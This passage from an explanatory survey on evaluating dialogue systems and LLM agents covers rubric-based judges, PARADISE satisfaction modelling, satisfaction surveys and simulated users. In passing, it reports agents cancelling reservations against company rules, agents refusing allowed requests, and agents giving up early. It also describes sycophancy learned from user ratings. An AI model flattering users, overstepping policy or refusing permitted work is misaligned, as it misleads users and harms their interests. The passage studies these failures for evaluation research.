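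In EverydayBench, a run passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and every component scores at least 3. The best two agents, both built on Claude models, passed 42 of the 77 tasks. The code checks and page checks only inform the judge, so a run can fail one and still pass overall. This makes sense when a web page won't load, but a run that exceeds a firm budget should probably fail regardless of its other qualities.

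*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) took the stricter approach. Its rubrics for food delivery, restaurants and travel consist of yes-or-no items such as "restaurant within 500m", and a run must satisfy all of them. Because the conversations are long, the judge reads them in overlapping sections, ticking off items as they are met and never unticking them. That could be a weakness in a case like Ana's, where an agent might put a hotel with a lift in Monday's plan and later swap it for one without.

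A rubric can also be bad. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that an item such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves the judge to decide what it means, which is the problem the rubric was supposed to solve. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that a poor rubric written by a language model can do more harm than having none. One remedy is to test the rubric. The protocol in *RubricCraft* (2026) includes checking that grades agree with people's, that they change when an answer stops meeting a requirement, and that they stay the same when the judge grades the same answer again. For Ana's trip, an evaluator could move the hotel in a good plan to the top of a long flight of steps and see whether the grade falls.

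When a rubric relies on live web pages, an answer's grade can change even if the answer doesn't. Huang and colleagues regraded the same answers after 30 days and found that the average score had dropped from 69% to 61% as prices and other details on the pages changed.

### How well judges agree with people

To validate a judge, researchers have people grade the same runs and calculate κ, the chance-corrected agreement from the previous section. κ seems to depend heavily on what the judge has to decide. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026) had a judge check runs against specific criteria. *iOSWorld* (2026) had one grade agents that operate a phone. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) had a judge decide whether an agent had fully resolved each request in a conversation, and separately rate the conversation's quality. *LH-Bench* (2026) had a judge pick the better of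 two pieces of professional work.

| Benchmark | Decision | κ between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | Does the run meet this criterion? | about 0.90 |
| *iPrefBench* | Does the run meet this criterion? | 0.89 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Did the agent resolve the request? | 0.68 |
| *iOSWorld* | Did the phone agent succeed? | at least 0.64 |
| Huang and colleagues | What grade does this component deserve? | 0.63 |
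| Gholami and colleagues | How good was the conversation? | 0.53 |
| *LH-Bench* | Which piece of work is better? | 0.07 to 0.08 |

The tasks and judge models differ, and some of these figures include credit for near misses, so the order is only suggestive. But it fits *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), where a single judge matched people more closely on wishes the user had stated than on those the user had only implied.

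κ can be middling even when the judge is good, because some questions, such as whether Ana's plan deserves a 3 or a 4, may not have a precise answer. In EverydayBench, two people grading the same components reached a κ of only 0.64 with each other, so the judge did about as well as a second person would. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) reports a similar result for travel conversations, with three people grading 100 runs.

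High agreement on one benchmark doesn't show that judges work in general. The clearest warning comes from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). Im ran 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, which has a key, and also had a judge read each transcript without the key or a task-specific rubric. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same run twice, but it agreed with the key on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed against the key.

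Keys can be wrong, as the previous section showed, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs by hand. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels suggest that the judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed 2%, while the key wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 11%. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent had changed a record when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the company's rules. The judge, a small model called GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11 even when it was given those rules. Without the rules, the strongest judge Im tried passed six of the 11. With them, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the runs that people considered correct.

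A polite, fluent conversation seems enough to win over a judge who has only a general question to answer. Gholami and colleagues found something similar when they ranked nine models by conversation quality and by requests resolved. The two rankings correlated at only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on quality but second from last on requests resolved, partly because it made few tool calls and the quality rubric rewarded efficiency. A charming, concise conversation is worth very little to Ana if the hotel she ends up with is fully booked.

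### Are the older measures useless for open-ended work?

The case for abandoning them goes roughly like this:

1. The older measures compare a system's answers with a list of right ones.
2. Nobody can list the right answers to an open-ended request.
3. So the older measures can't score open-ended work.
4. People mostly want LLM agents for open-ended work.
5. So the older measures are useless for LLM agents.

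The first premise is true of BLEU and the ATIS reference answers, but not of the Inform rate, which accepted any hotel that met the user's constraints, or of measures such as call length, which never needed a list. The second premise is true, as Ana's 3,000 trips show. But the third doesn't follow, because an evaluator can test an answer against conditions without knowing all the answers that would meet them. EverydayBench uses the same idea as MultiWOZ, with far richer conditions.

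The fourth premise depends on the agent. An airline's agent spends much of its time changing records, and a general assistant gets more requests like Ana's. Most requests have at least some part that code can check:

| Request | Checkable core | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel this ticket | The final record | Whether the explanation was clear |
| Plan our family trip | Dates, beds, total cost, opening times, no booking without permission | Whether the days suit everyone |
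| Should I bring my father at all? | Perhaps a few facts about access | Nearly everything |

Some checks don't need a scenario, which helps with tasks that nobody can list. Im's simplest evaluator compares whether the request called for a change to the records with whether one happened. It agreed with people about whether the task was done correctly in 77% of runs, while the judge agreed with them in 58%. A company could specify which types of request call for a change. Ana asked for a plan, so any hotel booking at this stage is an error. But the check would pass an agent that never replied to Ana, or one that booked the wrong hotel after she had asked for a booking.

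Scoring only the core misses a lot in a case like Ana's. A plan can have four beds, correct opening times and a total of €1,490, and still spend all five days on maritime museums. In *Trip+* (2026), which tests travel planning over several turns, agents could produce workable itineraries that matched users' softer preferences poorly, and the best score from simulated users was only 0.52. If the agent only recommends things and books nothing, a final database check would not detect the difference, which is one reason the Meituan team gives for using rubrics. Strict rules can also reject good work. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic grades with experts' verdicts on more than 1,300 runs by web agents, and the rule-based checks rejected many runs that the experts accepted.

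Evaluators can move some of the vague part into the core by assigning points to preferences in advance. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a plan gains two points for meeting a traveller's strong preference and loses two for violating it. Weak preferences count for one point, and a plan loses one point for splitting the party in two. Suppose both children badly want a cliff walk, Ana mildly wants one, and her father badly wants to avoid it. Taking everyone scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 3. Sending her father on a boat trip instead, which meets his strong preference, scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 6. This method needs no list of good trips, and here the sensible plan scores higher. But if there were no boat, the scoring could still favour taking her father on the cliff walk even though he can't walk far, because the others' points outweigh his. His limited mobility belongs among the conditions every plan must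 meet, and somebody has to realise that before the test begins.

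## Cost and satisfaction: how PARADISE weighs them against success

In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared the train timetable systems from the Torino calls. System A, which used yes-or-no confirmations, gave more callers the right information and needed fewer repairs. System B's calls were about half as long. Danieli and Gerbino could report both results, but they couldn't say whether System A's extra success or System B's extra speed was worth more.

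Walker and colleagues designed PARADISE to answer that question. They proposed asking callers how satisfied they were, then estimating how much success and each kind of cost contributed to the ratings.

### The performance function

A dialogue cost is anything in a run that an evaluator wants to keep low. Some costs concern efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the seconds a caller waits. Others concern quality, such as repair utterances, which the two sides spend sorting out a misunderstanding. PARADISE subtracts the costs from task success:

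Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is the chance-corrected success score from the section on task success, each cᵢ is a cost, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N converts a measurement into a Z-score:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

A Z-score is the distance from the average in standard deviations, which puts seconds, utterances and κ on the same scale. In the example below, calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so the Torino call with 23 utterances gets −0.83 and the one with 10 gets −1.51.

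The weights come from multiple linear regression, which chooses them to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones. Researchers measure the fit by the share of variance in the ratings that the equation explains. At 100% the equation reproduces every rating, and at 0% it does no better than predicting the average rating for everyone.

According to Walker and colleagues, once evaluators know the weights, they can predict ratings from the logs instead of collecting them. This would save a lot of money, but it only works if the weights stay the same when the system, the task or the callers change.

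### Sixteen invented callers

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with made-up data for 16 callers, eight for each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who got all four values right | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Mean κ | .83 | .66 |
| Mean utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Mean repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Mean satisfaction (individual ratings run from 1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |

1. **Find the predictors that matter.** A regression on κ, utterances and repairs finds that only κ and repairs are significant. The number of utterances adds little because it nearly duplicates the number of repairs (the two correlate at .91).
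2. **Estimate the weights.** A second regression, without utterances, gives Performance = .40 N(κ) − .78 N(repairs). This explains 92% of the variance in satisfaction.
3. **Score the systems.** System A's mean κ is .24 standard deviations above average, and its mean number of repairs is .69 above. Its score is .40 × .24 − .78 × .69, or −.44. System B's is the mirror image, +.44.
4. **Test the difference.** With so few callers, the difference is significant only at p < .07. Walker and colleagues call this a trend and recommend testing more people.

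So system B scores higher, although it fails twice as many callers. This is because the equation lowers a system's score about as much for ten extra repair utterances as for getting two of the four values wrong. A caller who ends up with a train from the wrong city in the wrong half of the day might not agree that the two are equally bad.

The result also is not evidence about the real systems. In Danieli and Gerbino's experiment, system A needed fewer repairs than system B, but in the made-up data it needed more.

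The equation can give badly wrong scores outside the range of the data. Suppose a third system hung up on every caller immediately. None of the four values would be right, so κ would be about −.09, but there would be no repairs either. The score would be .40 × (−2.39) + .78 × 1.51, or about +.22, which is well above system A's. This happens because every call with a low κ in the example also has at least 18 repair utterances, so the data include no quick failures. LLM agents can fail quickly and politely, for instance by refusing a request that the rules allow. Walker and colleagues recognised that simple addition might be wrong and that the equation might need interaction terms. Such a term could make speed count for more when the task succeeds.

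The same weights can score part of a call. Evaluators label each utterance with the attributes it serves, and an utterance that serves two attributes counts half towards each. In the worked example, system A's repair of a misheard departure city scores −.28 and system B's scores +.45. An airline could use this to compare two ways of asking permission before a cancellation, if weights estimated on whole conversations also hold for parts of them. Walker and colleagues thought they would, but said this should be tested.

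### Results with real callers

In their follow-up paper, Walker and colleagues applied PARADISE to two working systems. ELVIS read people's email to them over the phone, and TOOT looked up Amtrak trains. After each task, callers answered questions on a web form, such as whether the system had understood them and whether they would use it regularly.

For both ELVIS and TOOT, the caller's own belief about whether the task was complete replaced κ in the final equation. Speech recognition accuracy also mattered for both systems. Elapsed time mattered for ELVIS. For TOOT, no efficiency measure was significant, but the number of times callers interrupted the system mattered. Walker and colleagues suspected that people are poor judges of elapsed time and notice confusion more.

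The finding about beliefs complicates evaluating LLM agents, because a customer can be sure that an agent has booked a flight when it hasn't, and will presumably rate the agent as if it had.

The largest tests came from Communicator, a DARPA programme in which research groups built telephone systems for planning trips. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Walker, Passonneau and Boland analysed 662 calls made to nine systems in June 2000. Task completion, word accuracy, task duration and the average length of the system's turns together explained 37% of the variance in satisfaction.

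Oddly, longer system turns were associated with higher satisfaction. Walker and colleagues guessed that the long turns were the ones presenting flights, which would make turn length a sign of progress. To test this, they removed turn length from the model and checked whether a measure of flight information would take its place. It didn't, and the model fit the data less well, so they left the result unexplained.

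A second evaluation followed in 2001, with eight of the systems and 1,242 calls. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, explain that they wanted more realistic conditions:

- In 2000, recruited callers tried all nine systems within a few days. In 2001, frequent travellers each kept to one system over six months, so they could learn how to use it.
- Most calls in 2000 were for invented trips. In 2001, 694 calls were for trips that people really meant to take, and 350 of the others were for complex trips with several legs.
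- Callers in 2000 had read the details of their trips off a table, which led to stilted answers such as "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". In 2001 they listened to a recorded description and had to use their own words.
- Callers in 2001 received a bonus for completing an itinerary, after doubts about how hard people had tried in 2000.

The weights changed as well:

| Predictor | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
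| Task completion | .43 | .32 |
| Task duration | −.15 | −.44 |
| Speech recognition | .21 (accuracy) | −.17 (errors) |
| Length of system turns | .14 (in time) | .41 (in words) |
| System and user talking over each other | not in the model | −.15 |
| User's words per turn | not in the model | .04 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |

Walker and colleagues point out that the four strongest predictors in 2000 were also the four strongest in 2001, which is the best evidence that PARADISE finds something general. But task duration rose from joint last among the four to first, so using the 2000 weights to choose between systems in 2001 would have undervalued speed. Walker and colleagues attribute the lower fit to more varied tasks and callers, and suggest that duration may have become more important because more calls succeeded.

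As that last explanation suggests, the weights are not a reliable record of what people value, because a weight depends partly on how much the predictor varies in the sample. If we keep only the ten invented callers with a κ of 1, κ no longer varies and the regression can't give it any weight, even though those callers would still care about getting the right train. Similarly, a test of several excellent LLM agents could give success a tiny weight just because nearly every run succeeded.

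### What the dialogue-act tags added

The standard logs counted the systems' turns but couldn't distinguish an apology from an offer of a flight. Walker, Passonneau and Boland therefore developed DATE, short for Dialogue Act Tagging for Evaluation. DATE gives every system utterance three labels:

- what the utterance does, such as requesting information, making an offer or apologising (ten types)
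- which part of the task it serves, such as the destination, the price or the hotel (14 types)
- whether it concerns the trip, the communication itself, or how to use the system

"And, what city are you flying to?" is a request for information about the destination, and it concerns the trip. The systems built their utterances from templates, so a program could label all of them without errors.

Adding counts of these labels raised the variance explained from 37% to 42%. Many of the useful counts seem to have indicated how far a call had progressed. For example, a system typically asked whether the caller wanted a return flight only after it had understood the first leg. The original completion measure recorded only whether the caller had completed the assigned trip, some other trip or none, so it didn't distinguish a caller whose destination the system never understood from one who lost the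 connection just before the booking.

Explicit confirmations also went with higher satisfaction, but the Communicator systems that used them tended to collect several details and confirm them all at once before searching. System A asked about every item separately, so this finding may not support its design.

An LLM agent has no templates, so evaluators would need another model to label its utterances. Baidya and colleagues' experience suggests that many of those labels would be wrong. Landmarks are easier to get, because the tool log records when the agent found the reservation, checked the fare and made the booking.

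### Do the weights hold up?

The most detailed critique is Hajdinjak and Mihelič's *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006). They ran two Wizard-of-Oz experiments with a weather service. In the first, with 76 users, a person interpreted the speech and chose the replies. In the second, with 68 users, a person still interpreted the speech, but a new dialogue manager chose the replies. They deliberately excluded speech recognition errors, which they thought hid the effect of everything else.

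The models explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second, after about 10% of the data was removed as outliers. With the outliers included, the figures were 44% and 18%.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič also added up the scores on the four questions they thought reflected the dialogue manager's performance, and modelled that total separately. The equations for the two experiments had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, the number of times the service had no data to offer was the dominant predictor, with a weight of −.61. It was insignificant in the second, where the important predictors included κ and the proportion of the system's moves that checked something said earlier.

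Part of this instability may be statistical. Hajdinjak and Mihelič considered 25 possible predictors, about one for every three users. With 76 users, a regression on 25 unrelated random numbers would explain about a third of the variance on average. They removed weak and overlapping predictors, but choosing which to keep using the same data makes the final fit look better than it is. Neither experiment tested its equation on new users.

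However, the two experiments tested different dialogue managers. The new one was good at steering people towards data that existed, which would explain why missing data stopped bothering them. Hajdinjak and Mihelič took this as a sign that the ratings reflected a real difference between the dialogue managers.

The original PARADISE paper advises caution in applying a performance function to other systems or tasks, and does not claim that the weights are fixed. It recommends repeating the estimation across many systems and tasks to find out which factors generalise. The record on generalisation is mixed but not bad. Some measure of completion and some measure of being understood mattered for ELVIS, for TOOT and in both years of Communicator. But evaluators have not been able to estimate the weights once and then stop asking users, as was hoped.

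The equation can still be useful with a modest fit, because ratings of single calls are noisy (one person's 4 is another's 3) and much of this noise cancels out when an evaluator averages over many calls. But averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every call to the same system, so evaluators still need to test the equation on systems they didn't use to estimate the weights.

### Problems with the questionnaire

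Any fault in the ratings carries over into the weights. Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, reviewed the questionnaires then in use, including an early version of the PARADISE survey. They found that researchers had mostly picked the questions by instinct and hadn't checked whether the answers were reliable.

Hone and Graham objected mainly to adding up the answers to the PARADISE survey, writing that "one cannot simply add chalk to cheese". Callers say in the survey whether the system was easy to understand, how often it was slow and whether they would use it again. The sum of these answers is only meaningful if they all measure the same thing. A fast system that misunderstands callers could get the same total as a slow one that understands them, even though the two would need different fixes.

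Their review includes a worrying example from another questionnaire. Researchers had people rate a perfect, an intermediate and a low-accuracy version of the same interface, and found no difference in the overall scores, even with a large sample.

Hone and Graham then gave 50 statements to users of four speech systems and analysed which answers rose and fell together across 214 completed forms. They found six factors: accuracy, likeability, mental effort, annoyance, speed and "habitability" (roughly, whether users know what they can say). This supports keeping several scores instead of one, but it was only a first step. In *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, Larsen (2003) still found that researchers rarely validated such measures, including PARADISE's. Hone (2014) was still calling for a joint effort to validate the questionnaire in *Usability measurement for speech systems*,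 14 years after the original paper.

The timing of the satisfaction questions also matters. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), a handbook chapter, reports that an early analysis of published studies found only weak links between success, speed and satisfaction, while a later analysis of industrial tests found strong links for individual tasks. The later analysis, *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), covers 90 usability tests. Correlations between the measures ranged from .44 to .60 when people rated each task, but only from .16 to .24 when they gave one rating for the whole test. A monthly survey of how customers like an agent will therefore probably reveal little about what it did well or badly.

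### Predicting satisfaction with LLM agents

The closest modern counterpart to PARADISE is a method called PULSE. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tested it on OpenHands, an agent that writes software. After each piece of work, the chat window invited users to give a rating of one to five stars. Over 15,000 people used the agent in more than 36,000 sessions, but they rated only about 5% of them, which left 1,747 rated sessions to learn from.

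Chen and colleagues chose 15 features of a session, including the user's tone, the number of messages, the agent's mistakes and whether the agent pushed code to the project at the end. They then trained several models to predict the user's star rating from these features. The best model's predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance. Language models that read the full session and guessed the rating did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23. The user's tone and the code push were the most useful features, so a sign of progress on the task was again among the best predictors.

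Predictions this weak can't replace ratings, and PULSE doesn't try to make them. For each version of the agent, it estimates the average rating as

mean of real ratings + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

where λ, which depends on how good the predictions are, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, the model predicts an average of 4.0 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0), or 4.0. If the model is too pessimistic everywhere, the error cancels out in the subtraction.

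This narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average. In a comparison of two Claude models, the interval for the difference in satisfaction shrank from [−4%, 12%] to [2%, 8%], which was enough to conclude that users preferred the newer model. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike apart from the missing rating. Chen and colleagues checked this and found mostly small differences, although people who left ratings sent noticeably more messages.

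Chen and colleagues also compared the ratings with benchmark scores. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. With GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and the agent pushed code less often, which they interpret as people giving up. The ratings alone can't show whether the benchmarks leave out something that matters to users or users overlook faults that the benchmarks detect.

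Some researchers use the term "satisfaction" without asking anybody for a rating. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) gives each simulated user one of 20 preferences, such as wanting no questions, and checks whether the agent respects it. Rules check six of the preferences, and a language model checks the other 14. An agent might follow a user's stated preference exactly and still leave them unhappy with the result.

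### Satisfied with a failure

PARADISE treats user satisfaction as the goal to maximise. This was a reasonable shortcut for a telephone timetable service, because a caller who heard the wrong city could usually notice. But when an agent changes records out of the user's sight, the user can mistake a failed run for a successful one.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three people rated transcripts of 150 τ²-bench conversations without knowing the outcomes, and their ratings agreed well. They were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so satisfaction did not help predict success. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better as predictors.

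Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened agents and collected human ratings of the resulting conversations. The weakened version with the highest rating, 4.6 out of 7, was one whose conversation broke off in the middle of the task.

The 57.5% may not hold generally, because it rests on 40 conversations from a sample with unusually many failures. The raters were also outsiders reading transcripts, whereas a real customer would eventually have discovered a missing booking. Some of the failures may be mistakes in the answer keys, given the airline tasks' record of such errors. But Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar, if smaller, problem in mathematics tutoring, where 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated 8 or more out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

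People who read transcripts can sometimes tell whether an agent succeeded. *AURA* (2025) showed participants pairs of conversations from τ-bench. When two agents had the same process-quality score but different success rates, success strongly predicted which agent participants were more satisfied with. When success was equal, participants tended to prefer the agent with the better process. Perhaps it's easier to notice that an agent left something out when there is another conversation to compare.

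Letting users see the result before they rate it should help. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave failed website tasks an average of 3.55 out of 5 after the agent reported back, and 2.39 after checking the site. But checking also led some users to mark the agent down for doing what they asked. They had wanted only a draft, or to review the work first, and the agent had rightly stopped before changing anything. When they found the site unchanged, their satisfaction fell to 1.86. A rating form should therefore show the original request next to the result.

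### Flattery

Ratings can also reward an agent for telling people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that they were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with a mistake to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company attributed the flattery partly to its new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

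Both cases concern chat, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is for agents that do a job with tools, but it could arise there too. For example, Ana might propose a cliff walk for everyone on a seaside holiday with her father, who can't walk far. One agent praises the idea, and another points out that her father won't manage it. Ana may well prefer the first agent if she rates the conversation that evening, but probably not if she rates it after the holiday.

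The older systems were largely safe from this because they could do so little. Walker and colleagues used the PARADISE function as a reward to train ELVIS, but in their demonstration ELVIS learned only whether to lead the conversation or let the caller lead, so it could not learn to raise its scores with compliments. An LLM agent trained on ratings could learn to do this quickly.

Unlike raw ratings, PARADISE's equation offers some protection against an agent raising its score with compliments, because it counts only the predictors that the evaluator has listed. Compliments can still raise the score indirectly if one of those predictors is the user's belief that the task is complete, since a confident and agreeable agent may be better at creating that belief. For LLM agents, the success term should come from a check of the records, even if the user's belief predicts satisfaction better.

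An evaluator can also log flattery as a separate predictor. The regression then estimates how much flattery contributes to the ratings, and the evaluator leaves that term out when calculating the agent's score. A more convincing experiment would be to add compliments to half of the same runs, without changing the outcome, and measure how much the ratings rise.

### A version for an LLM agent

An airline that wanted to try this on its customer service agent could proceed as follows.

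An evaluation team could recruit people to carry out written scenarios with, say, eight versions of the agent, assigned at random. Communicator had 60 to 79 calls per system in 2000, so 70 runs per version, or 560 in all, seems a reasonable start. Some versions should be weak, because otherwise success won't vary enough to get a sensible weight.

**Log the predictors.** A short list chosen in advance is better than 25 candidates:

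| Predictor | Source | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Final records, checked against the key | Don't replace it with the user's belief |
| Corrections and repeated requests by the user | Labels from a model, with a sample checked by people | The nearest thing to repair utterances |
| Waiting time | Log | Separate the agent's delays from the user's |
| Questions the agent asks | Labels from a model | May please or annoy, so don't assume it is a cost |
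| Flattery, including agreement with mistakes | Labels from a model | Leave it out of the final score |

Unauthorised actions need a separate pass-or-fail test, because in a weighted sum a fast, pleasant conversation could make up for one.

Evaluators should collect ratings after each task, once the user has seen the final booking next to the original request. They should ask several questions about each aspect, such as effort or speed, and add up the answers only if they correlate. They should also record separately whether the user believes the task succeeded, and report any difference between that belief and the actual outcome as its own result.

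The evaluator converts the measurements to Z-scores and drops one of any two predictors that correlate above 0.7, the limit that Hajdinjak and Mihelič give. The evaluator then estimates the weights on seven of the eight versions, predicts the ratings for the remaining one, and repeats this until each version has been left out once. The predictions should at least be more accurate than guessing the average rating for every user.

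The older studies lacked this last test, and a method can easily fail it. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to improve an LLM judge by adjusting its scores for different types of user. On the data they used for the adjustment, the correlation between the judge's ranking of the agents and the agents' true success rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left out one type of user at a time, the correlation fell to 0.68, which was worse than with no adjustment.

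If the weights fail the test, the airline can still report success and costs separately. It's fairer to compare two agents' waiting times on the scenarios that both complete. Comparing them over all successful runs would also stop an agent from gaining by giving up early, but it would favour an agent that succeeds only on easy requests. With success and costs reported separately, the airline has to decide how many extra minutes of its customers' time one more correct booking is worth, the same problem Danieli and Gerbino faced in 1995.

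## Simulated users: how they are built and how they change scores

A simulated user is a program that plays the user's part in a conversation. Without one, the airline in the previous section would need people for 560 runs, and again whenever it changed its agent. A program can repeat all 560 overnight, which is why τ-bench and its successors use simulated users.

Developers use simulated users for three purposes, and each needs something different:

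- **Testing.** The simulated user works through a scenario with a finished system, and a scoring program checks the result. The simulated user should behave like the people the system will serve, or the score will mislead.
- **Training.** The system talks to the simulated user thousands of times and learns which actions earn the most reward. Variety matters more here, because real users will do things that the developers never recorded.
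- **Rating.** The simulated user's reactions become the grade. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, rank agents this way. An agent gains a point when the simulated user accepts its work and loses one when the simulated user corrects or rejects it. This only works if the simulated user can tell good work from bad.

Researchers built the older simulated users mainly to train dialogue managers. Much of that work came from a group at Cambridge University that included Jost Schatzmann and Steve Young. The group estimated that a typical collection held about a thousand recorded conversations, while training a statistical dialogue manager required about ten thousand.

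### Turn-by-turn probabilities

In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a simulated user that looks only at the system's last action. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, explain how it works. The two programs exchange dialogue acts instead of words, so neither has to understand English. For every system action a_s, researchers count how often each user action a_u came next in recorded calls:

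P(a_u | a_s) = (times a_u followed a_s) / (times a_s occurred)

A bigram model simulates a user by counting how often each system action was followed by each user action. If callers named a city 80 times out of 100 when a system asked where they were leaving from, the simulated user will answer that question with a city 80% of the time, on average.

A bigram user has no goal or memory. It may give New York as its departure city and, one question later, as its destination. Its conversations tend to be long, with changed or repeated answers.

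Levin and colleagues improved on this by allowing only sensible replies. Their model has one probability that the user answers the question and others that the user volunteers further details. These probabilities determine how cooperative and talkative the user is. In 2004, Pietquin added a goal and a memory. This simulated user counts how often it has had to repeat each detail, and can become more likely to hang up as the count rises.

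### A goal and a stack

The best-known older design is the agenda-based user, which Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The simulated user's goal consists of constraints, which describe what it is looking for, and requests, which list what it wants to find out. It keeps the dialogue acts it still has to perform on a stack, adding new ones to the top and taking the next ones from the top.

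In their example, the user wants a central bar that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number.

1. The program turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. That makes seven acts. The user takes the top two, inform(type=bar) and inform(drinks=beer), and asks for a bar serving beer.
2. The system mishears this as a wine bar and asks about the price range. The question puts inform(pricerange=cheap) on the stack, and the mistake puts a correction on top of that. The user takes only the correction and insists on beer.
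3. The system checks that it has now understood, which puts a "yes" on top. The user takes three acts this time: yes, cheap, and in the centre. The answer about price had to wait a turn, so the stack also works as a simple memory.
4. The system recommends Murphy's on Main Square. The user now has a name and an address, so the program deletes those two requests. The next act is request(phone).
5. The system gives the number. Only the goodbye is left, and the user ends the call.

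Price was not part of the original goal, but the program can add a constraint when a system asks about something the goal leaves open. Each turn, the program also draws a random number, usually a small one, that sets how many acts the user takes from the stack.

Schatzmann and colleagues set all the simulated user's probabilities by hand, without using recorded conversations. They trained a dialogue strategy on 60,000 simulated conversations, although it stopped improving after about 25,000. Then 40 people tried the system on 160 tasks. The speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong, but the system still recommended a correct venue in 145 cases (90.6%). So a fairly crude simulated user can be good enough to train on. They gave no score for a hand-written strategy on the same tasks, so it's harder to know how much the training contributed.

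### Language models as users

An agenda-based user simulator would be hard to use with an LLM agent, because another program would have to translate everything the agent wrote into dialogue acts. A language model simulating the user can read the agent's messages directly and reply in natural language, and the developer only has to write a prompt.

In τ-bench, the prompt adds a few general rules to the simulated user's private instruction: reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and stop only once the goal is met. Because the user cannot decline the goal under these rules, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes willingness as a fixed input. Pietquin's simulated user could hang up, but Mia Li, who wanted to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, will not decide halfway through that the new fare is too high and try another airline.

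Another problem is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, but users are often unhelpful. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write like users instead. They reversed the roles in about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so that the models learned to predict the person's next message and when the person would stop. GPT-4o briefly summarized what the person wanted in each conversation, without the details, and the models learned to write the person's messages from that summary.

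They then compared their larger model, UserLM-8b, with assistants that had been given a prompt to act as users:

| Test (in %) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 66 | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary (lower is better) | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1) | 15 | 1 | 64 | – |
| Reading as human to an AI detector | 0 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
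| Staying in the user's role | 80 | 39 | 94 | – |
| Refusing to be distracted from the goal | 89 | 71 | 95 | – |

In the test of whether a simulated user stays in role, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, slipped out of its role and tried to answer the question in about 61% of cases.

A stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. In tests by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on three of the six and lost on the other three. They conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, which is a stronger claim than their table supports.

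The choice of simulated user also affected the assistant's score. With GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, the success rate was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But some of the drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, leaving the assistant unaware of some requirements. UserLM-8b also made up demands far more often, for example that a function should be named "rabbit". Without results from people doing the same tasks, we can't tell which score is closer to what the assistant would achieve with real users.

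### A strategy that only worked on its own user

In the early 2000s, researchers usually trained a dialogue strategy with a simulated user and then tested it with the same one. In these tests, the learned strategies repeatedly beat hand-written ones. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) examined whether the learned strategies were really better.

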